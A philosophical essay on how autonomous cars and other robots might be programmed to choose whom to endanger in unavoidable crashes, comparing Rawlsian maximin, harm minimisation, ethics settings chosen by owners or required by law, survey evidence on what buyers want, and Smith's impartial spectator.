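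However, he lets the number of people count only when losses are equal, which would be rare in a table of estimates. Suppose the five pedestrians had a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving if the car braked, while the passenger still had no chance if it swerved. The worst chance of survival would be 0.001 if the car braked and 0 if it swerved, so leximin would require the car to brake, almost certainly killing all five.

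A designer could try to avoid this by rounding. If the car treated all chances below 10 per cent as equal, the two actions in the original swerve case would tie, and the car would then consider the second worst-off person and swerve. But who died would then depend on the width of the bands, and the designer would have to explain why they should be 10 points wide instead of 2.

### Whether a chance of survival is a good

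Survival is a primary good in Rawls's sense, but Keeling doubts that a chance of survival is. A pedestrian who dies gains nothing from having had a 5 per cent chance of survival instead of 1 per cent. Keeling, who credits the point to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, concludes that the parties in the algorithm's original position are choosing between gambles on a primary good rather than shares of one.

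The book suggests a partial answer. Leben treats the chance of survival as a stand-in for health, on a single scale of injury that ends in death. On this reading, a person with a 5 per cent chance of survival has suffered a slightly less terrible impact than a person with a 1 per cent chance. The measure is rough, since someone can be very likely to survive a crash and still be paralysed by it.

Treating chances as goods also has the awkward result that maximin can require the car to toss a coin deliberately, if doing so counts as an action. In the swerve case, a fair coin would give the passenger a 0.50 chance of survival before the toss, and each pedestrian a 0.52 chance. The lower chance is ten times the 0.05 that braking offers, so maximin requires the toss. The same happens when one person or five must die, since a coin gives all six a 0.5 chance while swerving gives the passenger none.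 Leximin would then bring back the coin toss, which Leben adopted leximin to remove.

He could reply that only the chances after the toss matter, because by then the car is on course to hit somebody. But he would have to explain why a person's chance matters immediately before the impact but not immediately before the toss. If he says only the final result matters, the difference between 0.05 and 0.01 stops mattering too.

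### A small enough risk

Keeling also appeals to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Applied to Harsanyi's two job offers, the axiom implies that someone who prefers the Chicago job to the New York one, and either job to a plane crash, would accept some risk of a crash, perhaps a tiny one, to get to Chicago.

Maximin violates the axiom, as a choice between two actions that affect 1,000 people shows. The first action gives everybody a 5 per cent chance of survival. The second gives 999 people a 99 per cent chance and the remaining person a 1 per cent chance. A chooser who is equally likely to be anyone has a one-in-a-thousand risk of being that person. Maximin still selects the first action, with 950 expected deaths instead of about 11, and would do so however large the group and however small the risk. But a chooser with continuous preferences, however cautious, will switch to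 the second action once the group is large enough.

Leben can answer that his choosers do not know how many people there are, so they have no probabilities for the axiom to apply to. This answer is consistent with the thick veil, but it is odd when the car has just counted the pedestrians. It also fits badly with leximin, which ignores the number of people when four have a 0.05 chance and one has a 0.01 chance, but takes it into account when all the chances are equal.

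He also does not think it irrational to accept a small risk of death, as people do when they fly somewhere. He says that a machine should follow people's own preferences about such risks if it has time to ask. A car in an emergency does not have time, so it falls back on default values. Those defaults should presumably resemble what most people would have said if asked, and most people accept a small risk of death when they travel by air.

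### Unwelcome deaths, helmets and age

The most obvious objection to the algorithm is that it kills more people than necessary. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replied that the result seems less strange to somebody who really does not know who they will be, and that any rule will sometimes seem wrong if a machine follows it consistently. He made the same argument to the physicist Sean Carroll in the podcast interview *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences*, where he admitted that his theory has implications he does not like. Every moral theory probably has such implications. But this defence applies equally well to all consistent rules, including harm minimisation, whose verdict in the swerve case seems much less strange.

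Another objection is that maximin can put careful people at greater risk. If a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, maximin will send it towards the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Jesse Kirkpatrick argued in the online magazine *Slate* that this was unfair to careful riders and might encourage them to leave their helmets at home. Leben calls the worry about incentives "just silly". Ordinary crashes are vastly more common than crashes in which a car must hit one person or another, so a helmet will nearly always help. Refusing to wear one would be like refusing to wear a seat belt because belts occasionally injure people.

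He is surely right about riders, but companies are different because they write the software that estimates the chances. In the reversed swerve case, the car swerves because its passenger has a 5 per cent chance of surviving the wall. If the manufacturer's model put this chance at half a per cent, the car would brake and protect the customer. A company could therefore gain by underestimating its passengers' chances of survival, without making its cars any more fragile.

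Leben answers the complaint about fairness separately. He says a car does not punish or target the rider with the helmet, because punishment requires an intention to harm and the program is designed only to make the worst outcome as good as possible. He adds that if people would choose leximin in the original position, it is fair by definition. Neither reply quite answers the complaint. The rider can grant that nobody meant any harm and still object to being hit because they took a sensible precaution, and the appeal to the original position works only if people there would choose leximin.

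Harm minimisation would also send the car towards the helmeted rider if it had to hit one of the two, but the rules can differ when more people are involved. Suppose the car can hit either one bareheaded rider with a 0.30 chance of survival or a group of five helmeted riders with a 0.35 chance each. Maximin sends it into the group, for an expected 3.25 deaths instead of 0.70. It gives someone who is slightly more fragile than other people priority over any number of them.

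Some critics want the algorithm to consider age, since a young person has more life to lose. Leben replied that designers could add this using the quality-adjusted life year, a health service measure that combines length of life with health. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that the car would need to know everyone's score before a crash, perhaps from devices that people had to carry, and that this would create social problems. In the book, Leben thinks that people behind the veil would have reason to favour those with more healthy years ahead. But he expects public outrage, and admits that from a Rawlsian point of view he is "skating on thin ice".

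The adjustment can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose that a car must endanger either a young adult with 30 healthy years left or an old person with 5. Whoever it endangers has a 0.1 chance of survival, and the other has a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each person's chance of survival by their remaining healthy years gives these values.

| Person endangered | Young adult | Old person | Lowest value |
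|---|---|---|---|
| Young adult | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Old person | 27 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximin chooses the option whose lowest value is higher, so the car endangers the young adult. The old person has so few years left that almost any danger makes them the worst off. To favour the young, the car must instead compare how much each person would lose. The young adult would lose 27 of their 30 years, on average, and the old person 4.5 of their 5, so the car would endanger the old person.

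### Rescue, care and the use of force

Leben does measure losses in the book, where his machines subtract each person's present condition from the condition an action would leave them in and apply leximin to the differences. In his example, one person starts with a health score of 90 out of 100 and five others start at 5. The first action would leave all six at 30. The second would raise the healthy person to 99 and the others to 10. The first is much better for the worst-off people, but the healthy person would lose 60 points, so Leben's rule selects the second, under which everyone gains.

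This departs far from Rawls, whose parties care how well off they will be, not how far they have risen or fallen. A self-interested person who might be any of the six would surely notice that the second action leaves five of them at 10. Leben thinks that people behind the veil would care about losses as well as final positions, and he wants to rule out harming one person to benefit others. That is a respectable moral view, but ignorance of one's identity does not support it.

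The change makes a great difference to rescue robots, which may have to choose whom to reach first. Leben works through several cases, giving each person's loss as a percentage of their chance of survival. A person the robot reaches first loses nothing.

| Who needs rescue | Loss to each person left until later | Whom the robot rescues first |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one other | 99 for either | Chosen at random |
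| One person or two others | 99 for anyone | The two |
| One sick person or two healthy people | 80 for the sick person, 50 for each healthy person | The sick person |
| One sick person or two healthy people | 30 for the sick person, 99 for each healthy person | The healthy people |

Leben thinks most emergencies are like the third case, because healthy people can usually wait longer. The last case covers disasters in which anyone left behind will almost certainly die, so healthy people have more to lose. He compares it with the evacuation of Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, where staff first gave priority to the sickest patients, then reversed the order as conditions worsened. He does not say that they judged the danger correctly, and he rejects the involuntary euthanasia that some of them allegedly carried out.

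Measuring losses also makes Leben's rule agree with Harsanyi about the two patients with pneumonia, since the otherwise healthy one has far more to lose. But the rule would still favor the healthier patient if the drug could save a hundred cancer patients instead. Leben accepts that in such an emergency a robot should let an indefinite number of sick people die to save one healthier person. The rule began by protecting whoever is worst off, but it now protects whoever has the most to lose, who is often the person who was best off to start with.

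Care robots usually have time to ask patients what they want, so Leben gives consent priority over the default values. He discusses Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee who had gangrene in both feet and refused to let doctors amputate them. He argues that a care robot should explain the diagnosis and recommend the operation, but do nothing if she clearly refuses. If she could not respond, it should call an ambulance, and it might perform the surgery itself if the ambulance could not arrive in time. Because competence is difficult to judge, he would have the robot obey any patient who can make an explicit request. This protects patients from machines that would override their wishes, but it offers little help to someone who can speak but is confused about their illness.

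Leben imagines a police robot at a violent robbery. If the robot does nothing, the victim loses 70 points and the robber loses none. If it restrains the robber, the victim is safe and the robber loses 10 points of liberty. If it kills the robber, the victim is safe and the robber loses 99 points. Leximin selects restraint, however much the robber stood to gain from the crime. Leben takes this to support using the least force that will stop an attack, with no role for retribution.

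With his numbers, the result is less comfortable if the robot cannot restrain the robber. The victim would lose 70 points if the robot did nothing, while the robber would lose 99 if the robot killed him, so leximin would require the robot to stand by. The result would be the same with ten victims, because the rule gives the attacker's losses full weight regardless of who started the attack.

Leben applies similar reasoning to war. A military robot should capture enemy soldiers without injuring them if it can, since anyone behind the veil might have grown up on the other side. It may cause civilian deaths only if more people would die otherwise, and he notes that the enemies it kills must be counted among the deaths it causes. He suspects that fully autonomous weapons are too dangerous to build, and is more hopeful about human-controlled weapons that will fire only at people who pose an active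 threat.

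## Self-interest and the case for cars that minimise harm

Leben expected self-interested people to choose maximin from behind a thick veil, whereas Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller expected them to choose harm minimisation without any veil. In a 2017 article, Gogoll and Müller argued that every road user has a selfish reason to want a law that makes all cars minimise harm, because nobody can tell where they will be when a collision happens. If they are right, a designer could justify this rule even to people who care nothing about fairness.

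### When owners choose the setting

A car could have a personal ethics setting, which its owner chooses, or a mandatory ethics setting, which the law makes the same for everyone. Personal settings are appealing in a society where people disagree about ethics. A post on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, argues that even if there is a right answer, we may know only that it lies within a certain range, in which case we should let individuals choose within that range. A sexist setting, for example, would fall outside it.

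Gogoll and Müller think owners would come to regret having this choice. As Hübner and White reconstruct the argument, owners choose between a selfish setting, which protects the car's occupants above all else, and a moral one, which minimises harm to everyone. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the article, presents its numerical example, in which three people are travelling in two cars and each is equally likely to be in either car. On average, 1.5 people die if the cars use the selfish setting, compared with one if they minimise harm.

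The figures follow if one car holds two people and the other holds one, the occupants of one car must die, and either car is equally likely to control the outcome. A selfish car carrying one person kills the two in the other car, and a selfish car carrying two kills the one, so an average of 1.5 people die. A car that minimises harm always sacrifices the person travelling alone. Averaged over the three people, the risk of death is therefore 1/2 with selfish cars and 1/3 with cars that minimise harm.

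Now suppose that you can choose a different setting from everybody else. This table gives your chance of dying.

| Your setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Your setting makes a difference only when you are alone and your car controls the outcome, because a car with two people in it saves them under either setting. The selfish setting then saves your life, so it lowers your risk by 1/6 whatever other people do, which makes it a dominant strategy. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone else has the same reason to choose the selfish setting, and once they do, everyone's risk is 1/2 when it could have been 1/3.

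The argument holds even though some owners would be willing to sacrifice themselves for a larger group, but only if other owners would do the same for them. As these owners noticed selfish owners taking advantage of them, they would change their settings too. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state has to require manufacturers to make cars that minimise harm.

Robotaxi passengers do not own the car, so the company makes this choice for them, but competition could have the same effect. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes an example from Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, in which two companies sell cars that prevent 80 per cent of road deaths. One company's cars still kill equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians, while its rival's kill nine pedestrians for every passenger, so customers would flock to the rival. According to *All things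 equal*, a study of experts on autonomous vehicles, Mercedes-Benz has already announced that it would put the safety of its cars' occupants before that of other road users.

Pedestrians have no setting to change, so they are not players in this game. The players' choices can harm them, but they cannot retaliate by becoming more selfish.

### Ignorance as a fact about road users

The prisoner's dilemma shows that a common rule can be better for owners than a free choice. Gogoll and Müller apply Harsanyi's calculation to deaths and injuries to show which rule is best. If people treat every position in a future accident as equally likely, the rule that harms the fewest gives each of them the best chance of escaping harm.

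Harsanyi and Rawls, however, imposed ignorance as a moral condition, so they can tell a rich man who knows he is rich that he should set this knowledge aside. Gogoll and Müller cannot, because their choosers are real people who happen to lack some information, and any who turn out to have it have a self-interested reason to use it.

A person is not equally likely to be in every position in a collision, even though nobody knows when or where they will be in one. Smokers do not know whether they will get lung cancer, but they would be foolish to assume that their risk is the same as everyone else's.

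The swerve case shows how much a person would need to know. Let q be someone's chance of being the passenger, so that 1 − q is their chance of being one of the four pedestrians. Their chances of survival are:

Brake: 0.99q + 0.05(1 − q)

Swerve: 0.01q + 0.99(1 − q)

The two are equal when 1.92q = 0.94, which makes q about 0.49. Anyone with a higher q is safer if the car brakes, although braking kills nearly three more people on average.

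To estimate q, suppose that every dilemma resembles the swerve case and that a person's risk in each role is proportional to the time they spend in it. These dilemmas involve four pedestrians for every passenger, so an average road user has a q of 0.2. Someone who rides r times and walks w times as much as average has a q of r/(r + 4w).

| Road user | q | Survival if the car brakes | Survival if it swerves |
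|---|---|---|---|
| Never rides | 0 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.794 |
| Rides twice as much as average, walks half as much | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Rides four times as much, walks a quarter as much | 0.8 | 0.802 | 0.206 |

A person with ordinary travel habits could prefer braking. Somebody who commutes by robotaxi and rarely walks anywhere could easily ride twice as much as average and walk half as much. They would know this from their daily routine, without having to predict an accident.

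The two-car example has the same weakness. Someone who always travels alone has a 1/2 risk of dying if all cars are selfish, but is certain to die if all cars minimise harm. This person is better off when all cars are selfish, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

People who never use driverless cars would want the car to swerve in the swerve case, but they would not necessarily choose harm minimisation. A car that minimised harm would hit one pedestrian to save four passengers, whereas a selfish person who is always on foot would prefer cars that always spare pedestrians. Such a person might still accept cars that minimise harm if the only alternative were human drivers, who crash more often, but this is a reason to welcome safer cars in general and does not favour one collision rule over another.

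### Can the equal chance be rescued?

A defender of Gogoll and Müller could point out that the law would last for decades and people's habits change. A student who walks everywhere may ride every day at 40 and give up travelling alone at 80. Over a lifetime, many people's q would move towards the average. This reply is good for the young but weaker for a 60-year-old whose habits are settled.

People also care about their families. A frequent rider whose children walk to school has a selfish reason, in a broad sense, to want cars to spare pedestrians, but family ties can just as easily lead people to favour occupants. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan which kind of car they would buy. When respondents imagined a young relative who was often a passenger, 57 per cent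 of the British chose a car that always saved its occupants, up from 23 per cent. When the relative was often a pedestrian, 50 per cent chose a car that always saved pedestrians, again up from 23 per cent. In Japan, 40 per cent wanted to save occupants in the first situation and 74 per cent wanted to save pedestrians in the second. Thinking about their families did not make these people impartial, since many favoured whichever group included their relative.

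Gogoll and Müller could also ask frequent riders to ignore their own habits. This would restore the equal chance, but the argument would then depend on a moral demand that riders have no selfish reason to accept. It would no longer be contractarian, and would essentially be Harsanyi's argument.

Perhaps they should make only the weaker claim that if most people's q is below the threshold in most collisions, harm minimisation is in most people's interest, and a democracy could adopt it for that reason. But this would not justify the rule to the minority who lose by it, any more than a vote among the five people in the swerve case would justify it to the passenger.

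### When the veil lifts

A person who had good reason to accept a rule behind the veil of ignorance may lose that reason later. In Pan's example, a driver called Johanna believes that everyone else has set their cars to minimise harm, but she still has a strong reason to set hers to put her own life first. She might agree that the same rule should bind everyone and then look for a way to escape it.

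Machines make this problem less serious than it usually is for theories of agreement. A person who has promised to sacrifice themselves can change their mind at the last moment, but a passenger has no time to reprogram the car. If the law fixes the setting, Johanna's motives during the crash don't affect what the car does.

They do make a difference earlier, when she votes on the law or decides whether to buy a car that obeys it. By then she knows how much she rides. Rawls thought that citizens would support fair institutions partly from a sense of justice, and many people probably do have such a motive. But Gogoll and Müller did not want to rely on it. They need people who know their own circumstances to support the law because it benefits them, and researchers can ask people about this.

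### What people say they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, so the sample did not necessarily represent the country. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* presents the full paper with explanatory notes.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median answer was 85. The next survey varied the number of pedestrians, and only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

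People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of the sacrifice. In the third survey, 259 people considered scenarios in which they were in the car themselves, in some cases with a relative or a colleague. They still tended to think the sacrifice moral. But when they imagined the sacrifice killing them and a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different programs. The program that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as one to buy themselves.

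People want other cars to minimise harm and their own to protect them, which is close to what Gogoll and Müller predicted for personal settings. However, in the last two surveys, with 376 and 393 participants, support for the proposed solution of legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could delay the adoption of autonomous cars so much that more people would die from the delay than the law would save.

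Hübner and White take these results to show that the public does not share Gogoll and Müller's reasoning. They may be right, but the last survey is weak evidence for this. Its scenarios put the participants in the car that might sacrifice them. In effect, it gave them a q of 1, and anyone who wants to live will reject swerving at that value. To find out what people would choose without knowing their position, researchers have to hide it from them, as some later experiments do.

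Later surveys have mostly found the same gap between approving of such cars and wanting one. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) summarises an online study by Joo and Kim in which people rated cars that minimised harm as more ethical and better for society, but trusted selfish cars more and preferred them for themselves. Takaguchi and colleagues mention a Chinese study of 580 people who were willing to pay more for a car that saved its occupants.

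Chinese respondents in another survey liked selfish cars rather less. In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) asked 460 people about a car whose brakes fail as it speeds towards five pedestrians. For each of four rules, they said whether they would design a car to follow it and whether they would buy such a car.

| Rule | Would design | Would buy |
|---|---|---|
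| Sacrifice the few to save the many | 56% | 44% |
| Minimise the highest risk of death (maximin) | 58% | 56% |
| Protect the car's owner | 39% | 42% |
| Hybrid | 84% | 77% |

The hybrid car protects its owner in any conflict with pedestrians and saves the larger number when only pedestrians are at risk. It therefore protects its owner exactly as the selfish car does, yet twice as many people were willing to design it. Sui concludes that people want a balance between avoiding self-sacrifice and minimising harm. The wording and order of the options may also have mattered, because the selfish car was described as directly sacrificing pedestrians and every participant saw the hybrid last.

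The conflict may also be milder when nobody has to die. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel found that people were willing to take some risk themselves for other people's benefit when a manoeuvre distributes risk among road users. Someone who refuses to let a car kill them may be happy for it to pass a little closer to a lorry to give a cyclist more room.

### Whether a mandatory rule would cost lives

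A mandatory rule could increase total deaths if it reduces the use of driverless cars. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 deaths over some distance and driverless cars with selfish settings would cause 20. If driverless cars do 70 per cent of the driving, there are 44 deaths, 14 from driverless cars and 30 from human drivers. If the rule reduces their share to 60 per cent, human drivers alone cause 40 deaths. To keep the total at 44, the rule would have to prevent two thirds of the 12 deaths that driverless cars would otherwise cause. It could not do so if most of these deaths happen in accidents where the car has no choice about whom to hit.

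Takaguchi and colleagues call this the utility paradox, and use it to defend personal settings. They argue that a person behind a veil of ignorance would choose whichever policy saved the most lives. If people are more willing to buy driverless cars when they can choose the setting, letting them choose is the policy that saves the most lives. Gogoll and Müller have much the same aim but recommend the opposite, mostly because they expect buyers to behave differently.

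In the surveys, people rated how likely they were to buy a driverless car from 1 to 7. Average ratings fell whenever all cars had to have the same setting.

| Setting for all cars | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Save the most lives | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Save pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |
| Save occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |

These figures support the paradox less strongly than they seem to. The question in the top row did not mention settings, so the lower averages might mean that people dislike having a rule forced on them, or only that they are less keen on a car once reminded that it might have to kill. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask how likely people were to buy a car whose setting they could choose.

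People's answers about a hypothetical car purchase are a poor guide to whether they will ride in a robotaxi. Waymo's passengers already ride without choosing a collision rule, and few can know what the car would do in the swerve case. They might hesitate, though, if the company advertised a rule that could sacrifice them.

A government that accepted the paradox could also change its policy over time. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest allowing personal settings at first and requiring cars to save the most lives once they have largely replaced human drivers. By then, people who disliked the rule would have no ordinary car to return to. The plan might well save lives, but a selfish person who foresaw the requirement would have a reason to oppose it from the start. The plan therefore does not secure the agreement Gogoll and Müller wanted.

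### Prudence as a basis for morality

Harm minimisation might be wrong even if it did lower everybody's risk. Hübner and White make this point with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Harris published in 1975. In it, everyone in a society receives a lottery number. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients and no organs are available, a computer picks a number at random, and doctors kill the person who holds it and distribute the organs. Each member is more likely to receive an organ than to be killed for one, so it seems prudent for everyone to support the scheme.

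Most people find this lottery appalling, although it relies on the same reasoning as Gogoll and Müller's rule. In both cases, people who do not know their future position improve their chances by agreeing that some of them will die to save a larger number. If this reasoning does not justify the lottery, it cannot be enough to justify the rule for cars. Something else must distinguish the two, and Hübner and White think it is the rights of people who would not otherwise have been in danger.

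Gogoll and Müller could reply that they never meant to offer a complete theory of morality. They wanted a rule that people with different moral views could all accept, and Kantians and utilitarians share a concern for prudence. We accept many traffic laws for prudential reasons, and we don't need a theory of justice to see why everyone should drive on the same side of the road.

But driving on the left does not require anybody to die. A Kantian who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save four will not change their mind on learning that the policy improves their own odds. They can use prudence to choose among permissible rules, but they do not think it can make a rule permissible. The prudential case may also be weaker than Gogoll and Müller suppose, because many people would find it frightening to live with the lottery, and a prudent person would count this fear against the policy.

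### The case for having no setting

Bracanović uses this fear in an argument against every kind of ethics setting. He expects personal settings to be selfish, and objects that they would treat other road users merely as a means to the passenger's survival and increase the number of deaths.

He objects to a mandatory setting because the state would take a decision about life and death away from the individual and would use some people merely as a means to save others. Here he agrees with the ethics commission that the German transport ministry appointed, which said that nobody may "offset" human lives against each other. He does not think a referendum would help, because majorities can be wrong about moral questions.

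He adds that utilitarians should reject the mandatory setting too. They usually object to the surgeon who kills one patient to save five on the grounds that people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks cars programmed to sacrifice whoever was outnumbered would cause similar distress on a larger scale, since nearly everybody uses the roads. The fear would grow if the cars also considered people's age, health or criminal record.

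He therefore recommends cars with no rules for choosing one life over another. He accepts that a mandatory setting would save more lives, but thinks the moral damage would outweigh the difference. He may concede too much. In his illustration, cars without settings prevent 80 per cent of road deaths and ethics settings prevent the remaining 20 per cent. But a setting mostly decides who dies, so it could prevent only a small part of that remainder. A smaller gain would strengthen his argument that the damage is not worth it.

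His prediction about fear is less convincing. People already know that a stranger's car could kill them at random, and most still cross the road calmly. Bracanović anticipates this reply and answers that people might care more about making their own decisions than about statistics. He also says that his point about fear is a conceptual comparison with cases that utilitarians reject, not a psychological forecast. But the utilitarian objection to the surgeon depends on how people would react. If a mandatory setting frightened nobody, a utilitarian would not have this reason to oppose it.

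The proposal also leaves open what the car should do. Hübner and White point out that the car will react in some way, whether its designers planned the reaction or let it follow from the way the car drives. The natural default is to stay in lane and brake hard, which many people seem to like. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which participants preferred this default even when it did not produce the most well-being.

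In the swerve case, this default protects the passenger rather than the pedestrians, exactly as a selfish setting would. Bracanović can reply that the car has not chosen the passenger over the pedestrians, because it would have braked whoever was in the road. That difference is real: if swerving would save the passenger but kill somebody on the pavement, only the selfish car would swerve. But designers know that a metal frame and airbags usually protect the people inside a braking car and not those in front of it. A company that wanted to protect its customers could therefore adopt his proposal with very little extra risk to them.

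## The impartial spectator and the ideal observer

Two companies could program their cars to brake in the swerve case for different reasons. One might believe, like Bracanović, that no machine should choose between lives, while the other might only want to protect its customers. Each person's chance of survival is the same whichever company made the car, so the two choices are equally good under maximin and under harm minimisation. Smith's impartial spectator can still judge the companies differently, because the spectator judges people partly by their motives.

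### How Smith's spectator judges

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith begins with how people feel for one another. We can never learn through our senses what someone else is suffering, even if it is our own brother on the rack. We have to imagine ourselves in their situation, and we then feel a weaker version of what we would feel if we were really in it. Smith calls this sympathy, and uses the word for sharing joy or anger as well as sorrow.

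Sympathy arises more from a person's situation than from the feelings they show. People blush for somebody who is behaving badly without noticing, and they grieve for the dead, who feel nothing. A spectator could fear for a robotaxi passenger who is asleep when the pedestrians appear. We need more explanation to sympathize with anger than with grief, because anger is directed at someone. Until we know what provoked an angry man, we tend to side with the people he is threatening.

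An onlooker approves of your reaction if, when they imagine being in your place, their own reaction matches it. In *Sentiments and Spectators*, Sayre-McCord explains that Smith bases two kinds of judgment on this comparison. The onlooker judges whether an action was a fitting response to the circumstances, which Smith calls its propriety, by imagining being the person who acted. They judge whether it deserves praise or blame by imagining being the people it affected and seeing whether they feel gratitude or resentment. The two judgments are connected, because an onlooker who finds nothing wrong with the person's motives will not share a victim's resentment, however badly the victim was hurt.

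Real onlookers are often ignorant or biased, and nobody can please them all. According to Sayre-McCord, this leads people to distinguish between receiving approval and deserving it. They discount anyone who misunderstands what happened or has a personal stake in it, and imagine how a well-informed person with nothing to gain would react. Smith compares this impartial spectator to a higher court where we can appeal when the people around us misjudge us. A company that surveys its customers about collision rules is still relying on the judgment of real onlookers, not that of an impartial spectator.

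The spectator's main job is to correct self-love. In Smith's best-known example, a humane European hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. He expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the thought of letting a hundred million people die to save the finger would horrify him. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to explain this. Through reason and conscience, the man recognizes that he is "but one of the multitude".

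A passenger who wanted every car to protect them, however much harm this did to other people, would fail this test. It is less clear what the spectator would think of a company whose car drives its passenger into a wall. Sayre-McCord quotes a passage in which Smith admires the patriot who dies for the greater number, but the patriot chooses to die. Smith also thinks some actions are admirable because they go beyond what most people manage. A passenger who grabbed the wheel and steered into the wall might well be admirable in this sense, but the spectator could admire them without approving of a car that made that choice for them.

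### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth turned the spectator into a definition. In his theory, to call an action right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, which others have interpreted as a feeling of approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the observer's six traits:

- Omniscient: it knows every fact except moral ones.
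- Omnipercipient: it can picture and use all these facts at the same time.
- Disinterested: it does not favour anyone merely for being that particular person.
- Dispassionate: emotions do not affect its judgment.
- Consistent: it judges the same facts in the same way.
- Normal: in all other respects it is like an average human being.

Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would make the theory circular. As the philosopher Jason Kawall explains, theories of this kind hold that an action is right because an ideal observer would favour it, not merely that ideal observers are good at detecting what is right.

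Some philosophers read Smith as an ideal observer theorist too, but Sayre-McCord points out that Smith wanted to describe the standard that "weak and imperfect" people actually use, rather than one fit for gods. Smith's spectator also judges by sharing people's feelings, whereas Firth's observer is meant to be unaffected by emotion.

Omniscience causes a problem for car designers. The table for the swerve case gives chances of survival because the car's software cannot determine who will live, but an omniscient observer would know. If this passenger were the one in a hundred who survives hitting the wall, the observer would surely approve of swerving. No designer can write that knowledge into software, so designers have to ask what an observer with only the car's information would approve of. This is no longer Firth's observer, who is omniscient.

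The requirement that the observer be normal also leaves a lot undecided. One normal person who knew all the facts might care mainly about the number of deaths, while another might care more that the passenger had trusted the car. Nothing else on the list determines which of them is ideal.

### Running out against a red light

The spectator and the observer both know much more about the people involved than a chooser behind the veil does.

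| Standpoint | Stake in the outcome | Knowledge | Basis of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser behind the veil | Will be one of the people affected | General facts or everyone's circumstances, but not their own identity | Their own prospects |
| Impartial spectator | None | Who everyone is, what they did and why | Whether they can share people's feelings |
| Ideal observer | None | Every non-moral fact | How the observer would react |

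Suppose the four pedestrians in the swerve case ran into the road against a red light. Their chances of survival are the same as before, so the equal-chance chooser still swerves and the maximin chooser still brakes. Either chooser might turn out to be one of the people who ran the light, and would then have just as much to lose.

The light can matter indirectly if the chooser is selecting a general rule. Suppose cars swerved for pedestrians who had obeyed the signals but braked and stayed on course for those who had not. Fewer people might then cross on red. But each incident would kill 3.81 people on average instead of 1.03, so the rule would save lives only if it prevented more than 73 per cent of these incidents. This seems unlikely, because people who cross on red already know that a car might kill them.

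The spectator can consider the light even if it has no effect on anyone's future behaviour. Imagining themselves as the passenger, who did nothing wrong, they would probably share some resentment at being driven into a wall to save people who had put everyone in danger. They would also want to know why the pedestrians ran, and would sympathise less with four friends who did it for a dare than with four people fleeing a man with a knife. If the company had promised its passengers that it would never sacrifice them, the passenger would have a further complaint, although the spectator might doubt that the company had the right to promise this at other people's expense.

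This does not show that the car should brake. Smith says that onlookers disapprove of anger stronger than they can sympathize with, and few would sympathize with a passenger who thought four people should die for crossing at the wrong time. Their crossing against the light strengthens the passenger's complaint, but Smith gives no way to measure how much, so anyone who treats fault as a reason for bearing risk would have to supply one.

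The pedestrians' families would have a complaint if the car did brake, and a spectator's response to it would depend on the company's motives. A spectator who thought the company had sincerely tried to respect people who obey the signals might disagree with its rule without sharing the families' resentment. If the company had only wanted to please its customers, the spectator could fully share that resentment, even though the car had done the same thing.

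### Whether the spectator merges people into one

Rawls objected that judging as a sympathetic spectator leads to utilitarianism, and that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly accept pain today for a greater benefit next year, because they will receive the benefit themselves. A perfectly sympathetic spectator, who feels everybody's desires as their own, will treat a whole group's gains and losses in the same way, and will accept one member's loss for another's greater gain. In the swerve case, this spectator would experience the five possible deaths as parts of one life and choose the smaller total, even though the passenger who dies does not get to live the years that the pedestrians keep.

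This is a good objection to a spectator of that kind, but Smith's is different. Sayre-McCord thinks Rawls contributed to the impression that Smith's spectator supported utilitarianism, though Rawls recognised that the connection depends on the spectator's traits. Smith explicitly denied that utility explains our moral judgments or sets the standard for them. His spectator imagines one person's position at a time, and a person with bad motives can lose the spectator's sympathy however much they stand to gain.

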